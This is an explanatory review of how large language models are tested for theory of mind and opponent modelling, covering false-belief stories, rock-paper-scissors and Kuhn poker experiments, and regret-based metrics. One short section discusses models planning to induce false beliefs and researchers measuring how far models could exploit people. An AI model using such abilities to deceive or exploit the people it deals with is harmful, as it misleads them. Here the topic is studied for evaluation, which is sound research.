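# Theory of Mind and Opponent Modelling in Large Language Models, and How to Test Whether It Guides Decisions

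## Theory of mind, opponent models and the difference between having one and using one

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. The term was first used in research on chimpanzees and later in child psychology. For the past few years, researchers have been testing large language models for this ability. Most early tests asked a model about characters in a short story. Later tests have models play games, which require more, because a player who has worked out what the other player will do still has to choose a move.

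Some models can predict an opponent's moves but fail to act on their predictions. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had several models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who spotted the pattern could earn close to 1 point a round. Llama-2 70B Chat, an open model Meta released in 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92.1% of the time. If it had always played the winning reply to its predictions, it would have fallen 0.119 points a round short of the best possible score. Its actual moves fell 0.857 points short, compared with 1 point for random play.

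### Terms

An *opponent model* is an estimate of another player's hidden information, strategy or way of learning. "This player always throws rock" is a very simple one. *Private information* is something one player knows and another does not, such as the card in a poker player's hand. A *belief*, in the game theorist's sense, is a probability distribution over what a player cannot see. The term does not imply that the player is conscious. In a poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the queen starts with the belief that the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, and should usually consider the king more likely once the opponent bets.

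A *best response* is the move with the highest expected payoff given a belief about the other player. Against someone who always throws rock, the best response is paper. *Regret* is the payoff lost by choosing some other move. If a win is worth 1 and a tie 0, throwing rock against that player has a regret of 1, because it ties a round that paper would have won.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone. In rock, paper, scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. In the opening case, the models that Riemer and colleagues first tried spread their moves roughly evenly, which is equilibrium play. This policy requires no opponent model, and nobody can exploit it, so it is sensible against an unknown expert. Against an opponent who always throws rock, however, it wins nothing on average, while always playing paper would win a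 point a round.

The *order of reasoning*, or level *k*, is how many steps deep a player reasons about the other player. In a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, a seeker at the lowest order notices that the hider usually goes left. At the next order, she asks where the hider expects her to look. At the order after that, she asks where the hider thinks she expects him to hide.

A *thinking* model may write out reasoning before it answers, while a *non-thinking* model must choose at once. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a thinking model can list the last ten rounds before it picks a move. This difference affects how to interpret a success. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), a test of 28 models, thinking models often copied parts of the scenario into their notes, which prompted them to give the right answer. Non-thinking models had to do the whole computation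 internally.

### Story tests, from chimpanzees to GPT-5

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children, and the *false-belief story* became their standard test. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to her box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble. The child knows it is in the box, so to give the right answer, the basket, they must keep Sally's view separate from their own. A second-order version asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. In another variant, the Smarties test, a misleading label on a container produces the false belief.

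Michal Kosinski tested language models on these stories in 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones to guard against memorised answers. The review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in the version Kosinski published in 2024, about the level of a six-year-old. Kosinski suggested that the ability may have emerged as a by-product of training.

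Tomer Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changing details that any reader would notice. In one of Kosinski's stories, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it holds chocolate. The false belief disappears if the bag is transparent or the character cannot read, but GPT-3.5 still predicted it. Kosinski objected, in a passage that *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes, that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks and written eight scenarios around them. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average score.

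*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) partly settled that exchange by extending Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's whole set, with up to four new versions of each story. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The best of 15 models answered 79% of the questions in the enlarged set correctly, but got every question right for only 61% of the stories. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's moved-object stories, but 20% on a reworked set that repeated or left out details and added second-order questions, and only 52% when those questions were excluded. So the objection about two hand-picked tasks does not explain away the failures of models of that period.

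A second worry is that passing one theory-of-mind test is weak evidence of passing another. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) point out that scores on different tests correlate poorly even among humans. They gave a version of GPT-3 and human participants EPITOME, a battery of six tasks that psychologists had already used on people. The model matched people on several tasks but made systematic errors on others, mostly where it had to work out what a speaker meant from what the speaker knew.

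Newer models do much better on the stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini on Sally-Anne stories. All scored full marks except Grok 3 mini, which lost marks on the second-order version. Ullman's altered stories may now be in the training data, so the team wrote new ones based on his principles. Claude earned full marks on ten of the fourteen new questions with thinking on and on four with thinking off.

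Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of alteration, which covered four of those questions. In one story, a character leaves a flower on a chest and goes out, someone else moves it to a suitcase, and the first character comes back into the room, where the flower is in plain view. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that she would go to the chest. De Haan and colleagues think that solving such items requires a mental picture of the room. A simpler reading is that the model recognised the type of story and gave the usual answer, which is the same objection Ullman raised. The two readings are hard to tell apart from the answers alone. The team attributes the overall gains to models finding the solution more reliably, not to a new form of reasoning about minds.

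*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o has a consistent theory of how desires and beliefs produce actions, rather than whether it scores well. One task was about choosing between two containers of fruit, one close by and one across the room. A second task had the same logical structure but replaced the containers with film screenings in 5 or 90 minutes. GPT-4o's predictions were humanlike in the first task, but they correlated only moderately with its predictions for the matching cases in the second (r = 0.48). A single theory should give the same answers in both. The paper tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the result is better evidence about the method than about current systems.

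### From history to payoff

Even a perfect score on stories leaves the opening case untouched, since no story requires the model to do anything with its answer. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, lay out what a game requires as a chain:

observed history → belief → best response → move → payoff

Their test bed is the two-place game of hide-and-seek. The seeker earns 1 point for matching the opponent's choice and loses 1 otherwise; the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The player uses the record of past rounds to forecast *q*, the probability that the opponent picks the first place. If *q* is above one half, the best response is the first place for the seeker and the second for the hider. The player's move and the opponent's actual choice determine the payoff, which becomes part of the history for the next round.

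It is tempting to read this chain backwards and infer a good belief from a good payoff. Each step of that inference can fail.

Winning a round does not show that the seeker chose well, because a seeker who flips a coin still wins half the time. A good move does not show that the seeker's belief was accurate, either. Suppose the opponent picks the first place 90% of the time. A seeker who forecasts 51% chooses the same place as one who forecasts 90%, and earns the same. Now suppose the true figure is 52% and the forecast is 48%. The forecast is off by only four percentage points, but it leads the seeker to the wrong place, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.08 points. Accuracy of belief and quality of play are different measurements, because the best move in this two-choice game depends only on whether the opponent is more or less than 50% likely to pick the first place.

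Experiments by Xie and colleagues support this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves. Its payoff as seeker against the most sophisticated opponent in the training set rose from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match. A second version, trained to spell out its steps, also played better. But when asked for the opponent's probabilities on six recorded matches, that version had an average squared error of 0.131. Answering "one half" every time would have given an error of 0.052.

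Other models reach the right move by default. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that identifying the opponent's strategy mattered more when the best reply was to cooperate than when it was to defect, because the model already tended to defect when unsure. A player can also make the right move by chance. According to *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a random move is a best response half the time in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, and 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. A 60% rate of best responses would therefore be slightly better than chance in Kuhn poker but far better than chance in Liar's Dice.

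In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) made it progressively harder to tell which of two types of opponent a model was facing. The larger models chose the best response most often in the hardest condition, even though the opponent's type was least recoverable from their internal states there. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that in this condition the models chose directly from the past moves and stated payoffs, without first estimating the opponent's type.

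An accurate forecast need not come from reasoning about a mind. In one rock, paper, scissors game, a simple frequency table predicted the opponent's move correctly 97.4% of the time, better than Llama-2 70B Chat, but a frequency table has no theory of mind. If the tester has supplied the right belief in the prompt, the model may just be copying it.

A model can also predict its opponent correctly and fail to act on the prediction, as in the opening case. Riemer and colleagues call predicting others' behaviour *literal* theory of mind and adapting one's own behaviour to it *functional* theory of mind, and neither guarantees the other. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, had the opposite profile to Llama-2. It lost only 0.074 points a round against the one-move opponent, although it predicted that opponent's moves correctly just 63.7% of the time.

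### Three explanations for the gap

A model may correctly state what another agent believes or will do, and then act in a way that does not take this into account. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) sets out two possible explanations. The model may lack the ability to turn recognition into a prediction or a decision, or it may have the ability but not use it under ordinary questioning.

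The clearest example of the difference between having a model of someone and using it comes from a set of stories called SimpleToM. In one such story, a shopper might pick up a carton of milk that has gone sour, and the model is asked whether she knows it is sour and whether she will pay for it or complain. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about the character's mental state but only 28.9% of the questions about what the character would do. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model probably did worse than that because it predicted what someone who knew the facts would do.

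A reminder of the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%. This favours the explanation that the model had the ability but did not use it. Saxena and colleagues are rightly cautious, because a reminder supplies part of the answer, so recovery does not prove that the model already had everything it needed. Continued failure would prove only that this remedy did not work. Showing the model worked examples had mixed effects, raising its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowering its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

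Sobotka and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the model represents the belief internally but the belief is poorly connected to the choice. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a variable from a model's internal activations, to recover the opponent's strategy at the moment of decision. In repeated games with two possible moves, the best response to the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. This gap between belief and play is smaller in newer models but still present. It largely disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two possible moves but returned in games with three.

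Different interventions can distinguish these explanations. Supplying the correct belief is the quickest way to find out which ability a model lacks. Xie and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4. Working from its own reported beliefs, the model picked the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. With the correct belief in the prompt, it picked the best action in 96.3%. So GPT-5.4 could choose well when given the correct belief, and its weakness was in inferring that belief from the history. A model that still chose badly with the correct belief would instead have trouble acting on beliefs.

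If the model has the ability but doesn't use it, an instruction that adds no information, such as "first write down what you expect the other player to do", should close most of the gap. The instruction must not hint at the answer, or this test becomes the same as the previous one.

The disconnected belief is the hardest of the three explanations to establish. If it is correct, a probe should find an accurate belief in the same decisions where the model's move doesn't reflect it, and changing that internal representation should shift the move only weakly. Sobotka and colleagues found both. But the effects would also be weak if the probe had found information that the model never uses in choosing, so the result narrows the possible explanations without establishing one. More than one explanation could also be true, since a model could infer poorly from a long history and also act poorly on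 what it does infer.

### Why use matters

A partner who correctly predicts that you will step left but still steps into your way does not help cooperation. A negotiating agent that works out the seller's lowest price but still pays the asking price wastes its client's money. Deception depends even more directly on using a model of another mind, because the deceiver has to choose actions for the beliefs they will produce. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), language models sent characters to different rooms of a simulated building so that each character would see, or miss, the events that lead to a chosen belief. Leading models could plan this, and succeeded more often when the intended belief involved no deception.

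Riemer and colleagues expect people to welcome this kind of adaptation from a collaborator and resent it from an adversary. They want developers to measure it partly to learn how far a model could exploit the people it deals with. A high score on story questions does not measure this, because a model can predict people well without acting on its predictions. Such a model is less dangerous than its score suggests, and if later training taught it to act on its predictions, the score might not change.

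## Choosing a game in which a model of the opponent changes the best move

A game can show whether a language model uses an opponent model only if different opponents call for different moves. Many familiar games fail this condition because a player can follow a sound strategy without knowing anything about the opponent. Others meet it, but a simple habit works as well as careful reasoning.

### Playing well without knowing the opponent

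In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows a Nash equilibrium cannot lose on average, whatever her opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither seat or the players take turns in each (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). She cannot win on average in rock, paper, scissors either, but she can in poker, because opponents who make mistakes lose money to her even if she never notices the mistakes.

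The superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find an opponent's weaknesses. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker, used a strategy that did not adapt to its opponents' habits. An equilibrium player bases her beliefs about the hidden cards on how an equilibrium opponent would have bet. So a player can have a high win rate at poker without a model of the particular opponent.

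A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gives up profit against flawed opponents. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012), which develops a statistical model of poker opponents, calls equilibrium play pessimistic because it assumes that the opponent is optimal. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) measured the difference with a neural network trained on two small poker games. The network received a record of its earlier hands against the same opponent. In the smaller game, it won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) a hand from flawed opponents it had met in training, while a network trained only against earlier versions of itself won about 0.03. When the team hid the earlier hands from the first network, it earned roughly half as much, so part of its profit must have come from play that suits weak opponents in general.

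Brown and Sandholm point out that a player who leaves the equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable herself, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment. A language model that plays cautiously may therefore have an accurate model of its opponent but not act on it because the opponent might change strategy. To rule this out, a tester should tell the language model that the opponent's strategy is fixed.

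### Habits that earn as much as reasoning

Using a fixed opponent creates a different problem. Murgoci and colleagues note that a game against a fixed opponent is a one-player learning problem, because the opponent becomes part of the environment, like the slope of a golf course. A player can solve such problems by trial and error.

Economists met this difficulty decades before anyone tested a language model. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. The market still captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. The rules of the auction produced most of that efficiency, but an observer who saw only the outcome could easily have credited the traders.

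In repeated games, the main concern is a player who repeats whatever worked before. Stahl (1996) wrote that this habit can lead to optimal behaviour in a stable one-player problem but is severely limited when other players keep changing what they do. It is hard to distinguish from reasoning about the opponent, even when information is hidden. In *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, Feltovich (2000) compared human play with a model that learns from rewards and with models that form beliefs about the other player. Both kinds of model predicted qualitatively similar behaviour, with play cycling around the equilibrium.

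Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed mathematically that the expected paths of belief-based and reinforcement learners follow variants of the same equation. In many cases they therefore end up in the same place, and the main identifiable difference is that belief-based learners get there faster. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players whose learning rules he knew and found that all four statistical methods he tested had difficulty recovering those rules from the players' choices.

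These results make a rising score over a long match weak evidence that a language model is modelling its opponent. Rock, paper, scissors rewards adaptation, but a lookup table can adapt too. Riemer and colleagues tested a small learning program that remembered only the last round's moves against opponents that always played the same move. It fell 0.083 points a round short of the best possible score, while Mixtral, the best language model in that first comparison, fell 0.542 short.

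### What the game hides

A game is harder to play from a lookup table when the model has to infer something hidden. This may be a card, a role, a payoff or just a strategy, and these are not equivalent.

Private information, in the strict sense, is information that the rules give to one player alone, with odds that both players know. One example is a player's cards in poker. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits the state of a poker hand into public information, such as the betting, and each player's private cards. Other examples are a secret role, such as being the werewolf, and a payoff that only its owner knows, such as the lowest price a seller would accept.

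A strategy is not in itself private information. In rock, paper, scissors, neither player has private information. An opponent's preference for rock is a fact about how he plays, and he may not know it himself. But a tester can turn a strategy into private information by drawing the opponent's style at random from a known list and telling only the opponent which one came up. Game theorists call such a hidden characteristic the player's *type*. *EpiAgent* (2026) does something similar with a poker prompt that describes four types of player and instructs the model to infer the opponent's type from the play.

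Counting the opponent's past moves is enough when only their strategy is hidden. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes how to do this in games where both players move at once. The player starts with an equal tally for every move and adds one to a move's tally each time the opponent makes it. The player then treats each move's share of the total as its probability and plays the best response. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, these estimates approach the true probabilities as more rounds are played.

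Simple counting can fail against opponents that learn. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), some of the rock, paper, scissors bots tracked patterns in the player's moves and always played the move that would beat the one they predicted. Beating such a bot requires working out which move it will predict, which is a higher order of reasoning, but the game still has no private information.

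A poker player sees her opponent's bets but often not his cards, so she cannot simply count how often he bluffs. She has to estimate his strategy from partial evidence, then use that estimate to judge what he holds in the current hand. Because the two inferences depend on each other, a small card game is a better test of beliefs in the strict sense than rock, paper, scissors.

### The rules of Kuhn poker

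The smallest useful card game of this kind is Kuhn poker, which *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* introduced and solved around 1950. The three-card deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King, ranked from lowest to highest. Each of two players puts one chip, the ante, into the pot and draws one card. The third card stays face down.

The first player may check, which means passing without a bet, or bet one more chip. If she bets, the second player either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. If she checks, the second player may also check, or may bet, in which case she must call or fold. If nobody folds, both players show their cards and the player with the higher card takes the pot. After a fold, neither player shows a card. A player wins or loses one chip after two checks or a fold, and two chips after a called bet.

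There are six ways to deal the cards and five ways for the betting to go, so only thirty hands are possible, and Kuhn could work out every equilibrium. The first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, and in all of them she opens with a bet on the Jack one third as often as on the King. The second player has only one. With the King, he always bets after a check and calls a bet. With the Jack, he never calls, but he bluffs one time in three after a check. With the Queen, he never bets, but he calls a bet one time in three. If both play this way, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

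Language models have also played larger versions, such as the three-player, 20-card game that Sobotka and colleagues used. The three-card game is easier to reason about because a tester can check every number by hand.

### Two opponents and a Queen

Suppose the tested model plays second and the opponent opens with a bet. The model should fold the Jack, which cannot win a showdown, and call with the King, which cannot lose one. It has a decision to make only with the Queen, which beats the Jack but loses to the King.

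Let *p* be the probability that the bettor holds the Jack. Folding costs the ante, for a result of −1. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King:

value of calling = 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

value of calling over folding = (4*p* − 2) − (−1) = 4*p* − 1

Calling is better whenever *p* is above one quarter, because it risks one extra chip for the chance to end up three chips better off.

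The value of *p* depends on who is betting. Since the model holds the Queen, the opponent is equally likely to have drawn the Jack or the King. If he bets every King and a fraction *b* of his Jacks, Bayes' rule gives

*p* = *b* / (1 + *b*)

Opponent A bets every King, 60% of his Jacks and none of his Queens. Opponent B bets every King, 10% of his Jacks and half of his Queens. Averaged over the three cards, both bet 53.3% of the time. But when the model holds the Queen, a bet from A comes from a Jack with probability 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, while a bet from B comes from a Jack with probability 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091.

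| | Opponent A | Opponent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets with a King | 100% | 100% |
| Bets with a Jack | 60% | 10% |
| Bets with a Queen | 0% | 50% |
| Bets over all hands | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Chance that the bettor holds the Jack | 0.375 | 0.091 |
| Value of calling over folding, in chips | +0.50 | −0.64 |
| Best response with the Queen | call | fold |

The best move changes from folding to calling when *b*/(1 + *b*) rises above one quarter, which happens when the opponent bluffs with more than a third of Jacks (*b* > 1/3). At exactly one third, calling and folding are equally good for the second player, which is why Kuhn's first player bluffs with the Jack one third as often as they bet with the King.

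### What equilibrium play costs here

At equilibrium, the second player calls with the Queen one time in three against both A and B, but this is not the best response to either.

Against A, calling one time in three earns 0.17 of the available 0.50 chips, giving up 0.33 each time the situation arises. Against B, it loses 0.21 chips compared with always folding. The model holds the Queen in a third of all hands; in those hands A bets 80% of the time and B 55%. Averaged over all hands, the rule therefore loses about 0.089 chips against A and 0.039 against B. The loss against A is larger than the 1/18 of a chip (0.056) that the second seat earns per hand when both sides play the equilibrium.

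Ganzfried's simulations show a much bigger gap across the whole game. He drew 100 opponents at random and put his algorithms in the first seat for 3,000 hands against each. The equilibrium strategy best suited to each opponent earned an average of 0.173 chips a hand, and the exact best response earned 0.576. His opponent-modelling algorithm reached 0.573 by the end.

Beating the equilibrium does not show that a player has worked out how a particular opponent plays. All the opponent-modelling algorithms in the comparison were well ahead of the equilibrium from the first hand, when they had almost no evidence about their opponent. This was probably because they began with a best response to the average opponent in the pool, which already beats equilibrium play when most opponents are bad. A language model could also beat the equilibrium with only a general idea of how weak players behave.

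Failing to play the equilibrium is just as ambiguous. Calling one time in three requires a player to randomise, and *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that language models without a randomising tool play nearly pure strategies in matching pennies, a two-choice guessing game. Their choices shifted with the size of their own prize and the order in which the prompt listed the options. A model that folds every Queen against B may have recognised B's caution, or it may fold Queens against everyone. The evidence for opponent modelling is that the same model, with the same card and facing the same bet, plays differently against A and B.

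### Matching the surface cues

A and B bet equally often so that a model can't choose the right move against both from betting frequency alone. If one opponent bet constantly and bluffed a lot, while the other bet rarely and never bluffed, a model could pick the right move with the crude rule "this player is aggressive, so call", without any belief about the Jack. With A and B, that rule gives the same move against both, which is wrong against one of them. Opponents in such a test should share the same surface cues but require different moves.

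It is also useful to include an opponent whose different betting should not change the best move. Opponent C bets every King, every Queen and 60% of his Jacks, so he bets 86.7% of his hands and looks far more aggressive than A. But when the model holds the Queen, a bet from C is exactly as likely to come from a Jack as a bet from A, and calling is worth the same half chip. A model that calls C more often than A is responding to his general aggression, which is irrelevant to this decision.

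Even when A and B bet equally often overall, a model that looks only at past hands in which it held the Queen will see A bet more often than B (80% against 55%, as above). Both always bet the King, so the difference comes from how often they bet the Jack, but the model could exploit it with a rule of thumb. One remedy is to show the opponent's earlier hands against a third player, whose cards appear only at showdown. The model then has to infer the bluffs from the revealed cards.

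Supplying the record also avoids a problem with live play. A model that folds its Queen never finds out whether the bettor had the Jack, so folding early can keep it from seeing the evidence that would have corrected that decision. Ganzfried notes more generally that a player who always plays the best response to her current estimate of the opponent may not collect enough information to improve it.

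Changing the bet size gives a further check. With an ante of one chip and a bet of *s* chips, the model should call if the opponent bluffs with more than *s*/(2 + *s*) of his Jacks. This threshold is one third for a one-chip bet and two thirds for a four-chip bet. Against A, who bluffs with 60% of his Jacks, the model should call a one-chip bet and fold to a four-chip bet, where calling would lose a quarter of a chip on average. A's record is the same in both cases, so a model that has only learned to call A will wrongly call the four-chip bet.

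Checking only whether a model plays differently against different people is a weaker test than this. *Poker Arena* (2026) scores opponent reading partly by how much a player's mix of folds, calls and raises varies between opponents, and partly by having a language model grade how specific the player's written reasoning is about the opponent. It includes the written part because two agents can take the same action for unrelated reasons. But the behavioural part rewards any variation, so a model that called B and folded to A would score well on it despite making the wrong decision with every Queen.

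All of this assumes that the tester has solved the game the model is actually playing. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected an error of this kind in their own earlier work. In one of their games, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The first release compared the models' bluffing with an equilibrium rate of 0.340, which was derived from different payoffs than the program used. With the program's payoffs, the equilibrium rate is two thirds among players with a low number. The strategy behind the old target would have lost about 1.05 points a round to an opponent who knew how to exploit it.

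The scoring rule also affects the best move. EpiAgent's version of Kuhn poker lasts five hands, and the player with the most chips at the end wins. A player who is behind on the last hand may do better by making a call that loses chips on average, so 4*p* − 1 no longer determines the best move. Scoring expected chips is cleaner for a test of opponent modelling.

### Measuring how much a game rewards opponent modelling

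Riemer and colleagues propose a general measure for this. Draw two opponents at random from the pool the test will use. Work out the best response to one of them, play it against the other, and record the regret per round. The average over many such draws is the cross-opponent regret:

average of [regret of (best response to opponent 1) when played against opponent 2]

If it is zero, one strategy suits everybody in the pool and the test can't reveal whether a model tells its opponents apart.

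In rock, paper, scissors against players who always make the same move, the best response to one player has an average regret of 1 across the three possible players. For example, paper is the best response to "always rock". It has a regret of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, where it loses a round that rock would have won.

The prisoner's dilemma can score zero on this measure. With the payoffs that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used, a player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If the pool contains only unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, defection is the best response to everyone. The score rises above zero once the pool includes someone who repays cooperation with cooperation and the game lasts long enough for this to matter. The score therefore depends on both the game and the pool, and a badly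 chosen pool can make a good game useless as a test.

When holding the Queen and facing a bet, folding to A has a regret of 0.50 chips and calling B has a regret of 0.64. If the two opponents are equally likely, half of the random pairs consist of the same opponent twice and add no regret, so the cross-opponent regret is 0.28 chips per decision. Averaged over all hands, including those in which this decision never comes up, it is 1/16 of a chip per hand.

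These numbers depend on the scoring, so they are hard to compare across games. The rock, paper, scissors matches in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* gave 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Under that scoring, the cross-opponent regret against the same one-move players would be 2.33, although the strategic problem has not changed. Dividing by the regret of random play removes the difference, since random play also has a regret of 1.0 under the first scoring and 2.33 under the second.

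A more serious limitation is that a high score does not rule out the habits described earlier. Rock, paper, scissors against players who always make the same move scores high on this measure, but a lookup table can still win it. It helps to report what the best single policy would earn against the pool. If A and B are equally common, always calling with the Queen earns about 0.008 chips a hand more than always folding, while calling A and folding to B earns 0.067 more. Almost all of the available profit depends on telling the two apart. If the tester also mixes A and B in random order and does not report winnings between decisions, a model cannot learn to repeat whatever won chips.

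## Comparing a model's predictions with its own moves

In a game where the best move depends on the opponent, the simplest test is to ask the model to predict the opponent's next move and, separately, to choose its own. The tester then works out the best response to the predicted move and compares what that response would have earned with what the model's actual move earned.

Suppose a model playing rock, paper, scissors predicts rock and then plays scissors, and the opponent does play rock. The prediction was right, but the model didn't act on it, since paper would have won. Now suppose the model predicts scissors and plays rock, and the opponent plays rock again. The round is a tie because the prediction was wrong, though the move was a sensible response to it.

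### Literal loss and functional regret

Riemer and colleagues define a score for each question. Let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ be the opponent's moves over *n* rounds, and *â*₁ to *â*ₙ the model's predictions of them. Then

literal loss = *D*( φ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*ₙ) )

Here φ determines what is compared, which could be the moves themselves or something behind them, such as a goal or an emotion, and *D* measures the difference between the predicted and actual values. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions, so a model that predicts 92.1% of moves correctly has a literal loss of 7.9%.

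The second score concerns the model's own payoffs. Let *r*ₜ be what it earned in round *t*, and *b*ₜ what the best strategy against this particular opponent would have earned. Then

functional regret = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*b*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*b*ₙ − *r*ₙ)

Dividing by *n* gives the regret per round. The formula does not include predictions, so a player can have very low regret without any explicit model of the opponent. Riemer and colleagues intend this because they want to measure whether a player adapts, regardless of how. Even a good learner has some regret, since it needs a few rounds to find out whom it is playing.

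To connect the two scores, they also compute the regret of an imaginary player who always plays the best response to the model's predictions. In rock, paper, scissors, this player has no regret when a prediction is correct. A wrong prediction leads to a tie, with a regret of 1 point, or a loss, with a regret of 2. If ties and losses are equally common, the average regret from a wrong prediction is 1.5 points. Llama-2 70B Chat got 7.9% of its predictions wrong, and 0.079 × 1.5 is 0.119, the published figure. So in this game the imaginary player's regret is just a rescaled measure of prediction accuracy.

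### Results in rock, paper, scissors

Each model played at least 30 matches of 100 rounds. In each match the opponent made the same move throughout.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round by its own moves | Points lost per round had it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
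| Llama-3 70B, answering directly | 72.4% | 0.444 | 0.414 |
| Llama-3 70B, reasoning step by step | 39.3% | 0.213 | 0.911 |
| Mistral Large 2, answering directly | 91.1% | 0.181 | 0.133 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 and Mixtral date from 2023 and are outdated. The other models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is more useful for showing how to run the test than for judging current systems.

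The large gaps for Llama-2 and Mixtral partly reflect how the team asked for predictions. They gave the model a written log of the match that stopped just before the opponent's next move, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible continuation. Language models first learn to continue text, and a log with dozens of identical lines is easy to continue. For its own move, the model instead had to answer a question about which option it would choose.

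When the team also asked Mixtral for its prediction as a question, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When Mixtral had to reason step by step before predicting, accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is chance level. Llama-3 answered both questions in the same direct format, and its moves did almost as well as its predictions would have done (0.444 against 0.414). So much of the gap in the opening case could come from an unusually easy way of asking for the prediction.

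The gap does not disappear, though. Riemer and colleagues also used the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players favour different options but earn nothing unless they pick the same one. A player earns 10 points for matching on its own favourite and 7 for matching on the partner's. Against a partner who always picked the same option, Mistral Large 2 gave its predictions and its moves in the same format and predicted 93.5% of the partner's moves correctly. If it had followed those predictions, it would have scored 0.575 points a round below the best possible, but its actual moves scored 1.955 below. A player who always insisted on its own favourite would fall 3.5 points short on average, because it would lose nothing when the partner's fixed choice was that favourite and 7 points when it wasn't.

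Llama-3 also played badly when the prompt contained the opponent's actual next move. It lost 0.238 points a round in rock, paper, scissors and 1.343 in the Battle of the Sexes. The lookup table, which learned only by trial and error, lost 0.083 and 0.211 in the same games. Poor prediction cannot explain Llama-3's losses, because it did not have to predict anything.

In one variant, the prompt contained the opponent's next move but not the record of earlier rounds, and Llama-3 lost 1.275 points a round in rock, paper, scissors, which is worse than random play. The options had neutral labels (J, F and B), so without the record Llama-3 had to work out from the payoff rules which letter beat which. With the record, it could see which letter had been winning. Its better scores with the record may therefore come more from repeating successful moves than from responding to the opponent's predicted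 move.

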